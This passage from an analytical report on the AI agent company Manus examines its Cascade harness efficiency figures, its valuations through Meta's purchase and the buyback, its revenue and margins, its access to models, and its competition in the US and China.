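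None of these trials can separate the harness's effect from the model's. Manus and Operator used different models, tools and safety rules, so a successful train booking could be due to any of these. To measure what the harness adds, someone would have to run the same version of Claude in Manus and in a much simpler harness, on the same tasks, several times each.

OpenManus, an open-source copy that appeared almost immediately after the launch, offered a chance to do something close to this. Its developers reportedly built it in hours, which is good evidence that other programmers could quickly reproduce the basic loop of an agent, but poor evidence that they had reproduced the product. One claim that OpenManus matched 90% of the launch video came with no stated method, and a video of chosen successes would be a poor test anyway. A comparison by Guojin Securities, a Chinese brokerage, covered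 only one task, which cannot establish much when agents can produce working code on one attempt and broken code on the next.

### Cascade

In October 2025, Manus reported that a rebuilt engine had cut the average task time from 15 minutes in April to just under four. On 28 September 2026, it released Manus 2.0 with a new harness called Cascade. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run in "one tested configuration".

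Cost fell by more than token use, so the average cost per token also fell, by about 11%. Better use of the cache, sending more work to cheaper models, or spending less on servers could explain this, but the announcement does not break down the saving. 虎嗅网's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026), a report on the company's funding and recruitment, stresses that the figures come from a single test set-up and are not an overall average. It adds that price was once the biggest complaint about Manus.

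Cascade starts each project with few capabilities and adds specialised ones when the work needs them. This sounds like the approach Ji advised against in 2025. The company may have found a way to do it without invalidating the cache, as the makers of Cursor seem to have done. *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs*, by Yee and two Cursor colleagues, reports that changes to Cursor's harness cut users' token costs by 7% without making the agent worse. The changes included loading tools only when needed and reusing more of the cache.

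ClawBeat's *Aider, Claude Code, and OpenClaw ran an identical model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The New Stack, reports a much larger gap, a 70-fold difference in token use among three agents running the same model on the same task. Even if the true gap is far smaller, a harness can have a large effect on the bill. But an agent that uses fewer tokens isn't necessarily better, since it may have checked less of its work.

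The Cascade figures show that the company could still find large savings in its own harness, at least for one kind of job. But they compare Manus only with an older version of Manus, and the announcement's promise of "better results" has no number to support it.

The day after releasing Manus 2.0, the company introduced Manus Flex, which lets customers connect their own API key from a supported provider. The customer pays that provider directly for the model, and Manus supplies the harness and the computers. Outside testers can now choose a model and run it in both Manus and a competing harness, which was not possible in March 2025.

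## What sales, investors and suppliers show about the strategy

Two companies that train their own models, ByteDance and Meta, have reportedly tried to buy Xiao's company. In early 2024, Xiao reportedly refused a $30 million offer for Monica from ByteDance, though the offer is unconfirmed. It would have been about three times Monica's annualized revenue if that had already reached $10 million. In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for the company behind both Monica and Manus, about 20 times its annualized revenue of $100 million.

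Meta's $2 billion offer counts against the claim that any competent team could reproduce Manus, because a company with its own models and thousands of engineers has little reason to pay that much for something it can easily copy. Meta may, however, have been paying for the staff, the customers or a few months' lead. Xiao's statement on the sale is harder to reconcile with his long-standing argument that an application company could last without a model company behind it. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that joining Meta would let Manus "build on a stronger, more sustainable foundation", although founders tend to say such things when they sell.

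### What buyers and investors paid

| Date | Price or valuation | Annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $30 million, ByteDance's reported offer for Monica | About $10 million | About 3 |
| Spring 2025 | About $500 million, funding round led by Benchmark | Not published | Unknown |
| December 2025 | About $2 billion, Meta's purchase | $100 million | 20 |
| August 2026 | $2 billion, buyback from Meta | $400–500 million | 4 to 5 |
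| October 2026 | $4 billion, reported valuation in new funding round | $400–500 million | 8 to 10 |

The December ratio depends on the figures used. Manus reported $100 million in recurring revenue and a total run rate of more than $125 million, including usage fees and other income. Using the total run rate lowers the ratio to 16. In *Gross profit per token* (2025), the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts Meta's price at $2.5 billion, which raises the ratio back to 20.

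China's order of 27 April 2026 resulted from a security review of foreign investment and was unrelated to whether Manus was a wrapper, but it distorted the later prices. Former investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). They paid the same price as Meta had, although revenue had grown at least fourfold since Meta's purchase, because Meta had to sell.

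The $500 million funding round in October reportedly valued the company at $4 billion, double the buyback price, but much of that increase probably reflects how low the buyback price was. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose a valuation. The $4 billion figure comes from press reports, and *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, says it includes the new money. Excluding that money, investors valued the business at about $3.5 billion, or seven to nine times annualized revenue.

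DoNews's column *大厂夹缝中的Manus* ("Manus in the gap between the giants", 2026) points out that Manus had become cheaper relative to its revenue than when Meta bought it. That need not make it a bargain, because investors may have expected slower growth or doubted that the revenue would last. The April order had also shown that a large foreign company might not be allowed to buy them out.

### What the revenue shows

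Manus's sales show that people will pay for a product built on someone else's model. Manus introduced subscriptions in March 2025, and on 20 August Ji announced an annual revenue run rate of $90 million (TechNode, *Manus AI reports 90 million annualized revenue*, 2025).

Revenue grew less steadily than the headline figures suggest. In December, Manus reported that revenue had grown by more than 20% a month since it released Manus 1.5 in October. Two months of growth at that rate would take revenue from about $87 million in mid-October to $125 million in mid-December. If the company measured revenue the same way each time, it was earning no more in mid-October than in August. ChatGPT agent came out in July, but these figures don't show that it caused the pause.

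Annualized revenue also assumes that customers stay. Someone who pays $39 to make one presentation and then cancels adds $468 to annualized revenue but only $39 to sales. The company has not announced what share of subscribers renew, which would be much better evidence of a lasting business.

The jump to $400–500 million by the end of June 2026 is impressive but hard to interpret, because it happened while Meta owned Manus. 虎嗅网 takes the figure from Caixin and The Information, an American technology publication, and Sacra independently estimates $450 million. According to DoNews, within two months of the purchase Meta had added Manus to Ads Manager, its tool for buying advertisements, and opened it to more than 10 million advertisers. Meta then added it to WhatsApp Business and Instagram. Guo Tao, an adviser to Wuhan's commerce bureau, told DoNews that growth would probably slow sharply if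 much of the revenue had come through Meta.

Sacra reports that Meta had finished separating its operations from Manus by 11 June, so the end-of-June figure may already reflect some losses. But that figure is too early to show how many of the customers Meta brought in would stay. The October funding reports used the same June figure.

The separation also meant losing some of the user data that Xiao had hoped would set his products apart. 华侨网 reports that in August Manus asked some users to back up their files and deleted part of the data created after Meta's purchase.

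### What is left after paying for models

A company that resells an expensive input can have large sales and no profit. In March 2025 Manus was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task for the use of its model and not yet charging users, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. Salesforce, the business software company, was then charging customers the same amount for each customer-service task its agent completed.

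Sacra lists a $39 monthly plan. At $2 a task, a subscriber would use up the fee with about 20 tasks, or one each working day, before Manus had paid for servers or staff. Manus limits use with credits, and its cost per task has presumably fallen since, but it also has to cover the tasks of people who pay nothing. 虎嗅网 cites a report that Manus had 4.5 million registered users in December 2025, of whom about 5% paid. That would be 225,000 subscribers paying an average of $37 a month, which fits the price list, and more than four million users who don't pay.

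Manus's token count gives another rough check. It had processed more than 147 trillion tokens by mid-December 2025. At the prices Ji quoted for Claude Sonnet, reading that many tokens would cost about $441 million without caching and about $44 million if every token came from the cache. Actual sales over those months were probably well below $100 million, because the run rate had started near zero in March. Manus also used other models and may have negotiated discounts, so its real bill could lie outside this range. But with sales that low, it could not have paid anything close to $441 million out of revenue.

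There is no reliable public figure for Manus's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service). DoNews puts it at about 50% without giving a source. Tunguz uses the same number and says in a footnote that it is an estimate based on typical agent businesses. He puts the average for listed software companies at 71–72%. At $450 million in annual revenue, each ten points of margin are worth $45 million a year, so investors who can see the real number know far more about the strategy than the public does.

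API calls are the main expense of running an agent, which weakens Sacra's argument that Manus's marginal costs are low because each new user mainly generates API calls and requires little extra hardware or labour. The expense also grows as the product improves. Wide Research, a feature Manus added in July 2025, can use up to 100 agents on one request.

Some costs have come down. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Manus had cut its computing costs by 68% using AWS services. This is a supplier's advertisement, and the figure seems to cover the computers Manus's agents use, not the fees for models. The saving in Manus's one published test of Cascade is more relevant. Cheaper models would help too, but competitors could buy them at the same price.

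### Access to models

Manus's published announcements do not show which models it uses at the end of 2026. In July 2025, Zhang Tao apparently named only Anthropic's and Google's models. That December, AWS reported that Manus was using Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several companies. Sacra's profile names Claude, but parts of the profile are out of date, since its description of the subscription plans still mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

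Ownership now matters more than it did at the launch. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, including China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a company cannot avoid it by having an office in Singapore. OpenAI also leaves mainland China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there, based on the customer's location rather than its ownership.

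Anthropic's ownership rule was not an obstacle while Meta owned Manus. After the buyback, Tencent, which had taken over Benchmark's stake, became the largest shareholder, and a person close to the deal told 联合早报 that Chinese capital now led the ownership. Whether Chinese companies hold more than half depends on how the shares are divided, which Butterfly Effect has not made public, and on how Anthropic counts the founders and the investment funds. The order that made Manus independent again may therefore have made its access to Claude less secure, though nothing in the reports of the October round suggests that Anthropic has cut it off.

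The usual defence is that an application company can switch models. 虎嗅网 argues that as long as the leading models are close in ability, Manus can make their developers compete on price. DoNews goes further and treats independence as the product's main attraction, since Manus need not favour any one company's model or online services. Sacra adds that business customers increasingly want software that does not tie them to one supplier. Manus's apparent switch from Qwen to Google's models in 2025 suggests that it can change models quickly.

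Switching suppliers protects Manus well if one of them raises its prices. It works less well if the best model for agents is far ahead of the next, because Manus would have to pay more or offer a worse product. It also gives little protection if several American companies adopt similar ownership rules, or if they all sell their own agents. If Manus lost its access to a model, Manus Flex could let some customers keep using it through their own API keys, unless the model company objected to that too.

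### Competition from model companies and platforms

Xiao told Zhang Xiaojun that application companies and model companies need not be opponents, but by 2026 they were selling similar products to the same people. OpenAI had combined its browsing, research and coding tools in ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic had released Claude Cowork. 虎嗅网 argues that the model companies were training models to use tools and computers independently of Manus, and that an agent was the obvious way to sell that ability. It rejects the common story that Manus proved the market and the model companies then followed. On this account, an application company grows faster when its product is close to its supplier's main business, but its lead is also shorter.

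Manus survived the first competing agents from model companies. A month after ChatGPT agent appeared, Manus's annualized revenue was $90 million. The following June, five months after Cowork appeared, it was at least four times that. Annualized revenue at Perplexity, an AI search company, rose from $305 million to $450 million within a month of the company releasing its own agent in February 2026 and starting to charge by usage. These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that a model company's agent will quickly eliminate its competitors.

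But the suppliers grew too. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-May 2026, mostly because of Claude Code and other agent tools. Manus also grew about fivefold, over a slightly longer period, but it started from a base 90 times smaller and had Meta's advertisers as potential customers. Its growth was part of a wider boom, and there is no sign that it was taking business from its supplier.

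The newest competitors have distribution that Manus has lost. Meta released Muse about three months after it finished separating from Manus, and people downloaded Muse more than five million times in 22 days. OpenAI responded with an always-on agent called dots. Both compete more directly with Cue than with the original Manus. Sacra points out that large companies can also sell agents cheaply to attract customers to their other services, whereas Manus has to make money on the agent itself.

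### The planned Chinese version

Manus's use of American models kept it out of China, so the company is working with Chinese model makers on a domestic version, but it has not named a partner or a release date. An earlier attempt to use Chinese models failed. 虎嗅网 reports that in early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), personally promoted a plan to run all of Manus's functions on open Qwen models and Chinese computing hardware. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and cut its team in China.

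Open models would make Manus much less dependent on its suppliers. Once Manus has downloaded one, the model's maker cannot easily take it away, and Manus can run it on rented computers or choose among companies that host it. Manus would still have to pay for computing, and competitors could use the same model.

Competition in China may be a harder problem than supply. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, had about 21 million visits in a month. Alibaba has merged several agents into Qwen Office, which works closely with its workplace messaging app, DingTalk. ByteDance has moved the team behind its workplace app, Feishu, into Doubao. Visits don't measure how many people pay, but all three companies can add a free agent to software people already use.

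In China, Manus would have to persuade people to pay for a separate agent when they rarely pay for such software. DoNews cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that Chinese businesses will spend 44.9 billion yuan on AI agents in 2026, while the consumer market is worth a few billion. Xiao chose to sell Monica to consumers overseas, but most of the spending in China comes from businesses, and Manus would compete for it with its own largest shareholder.
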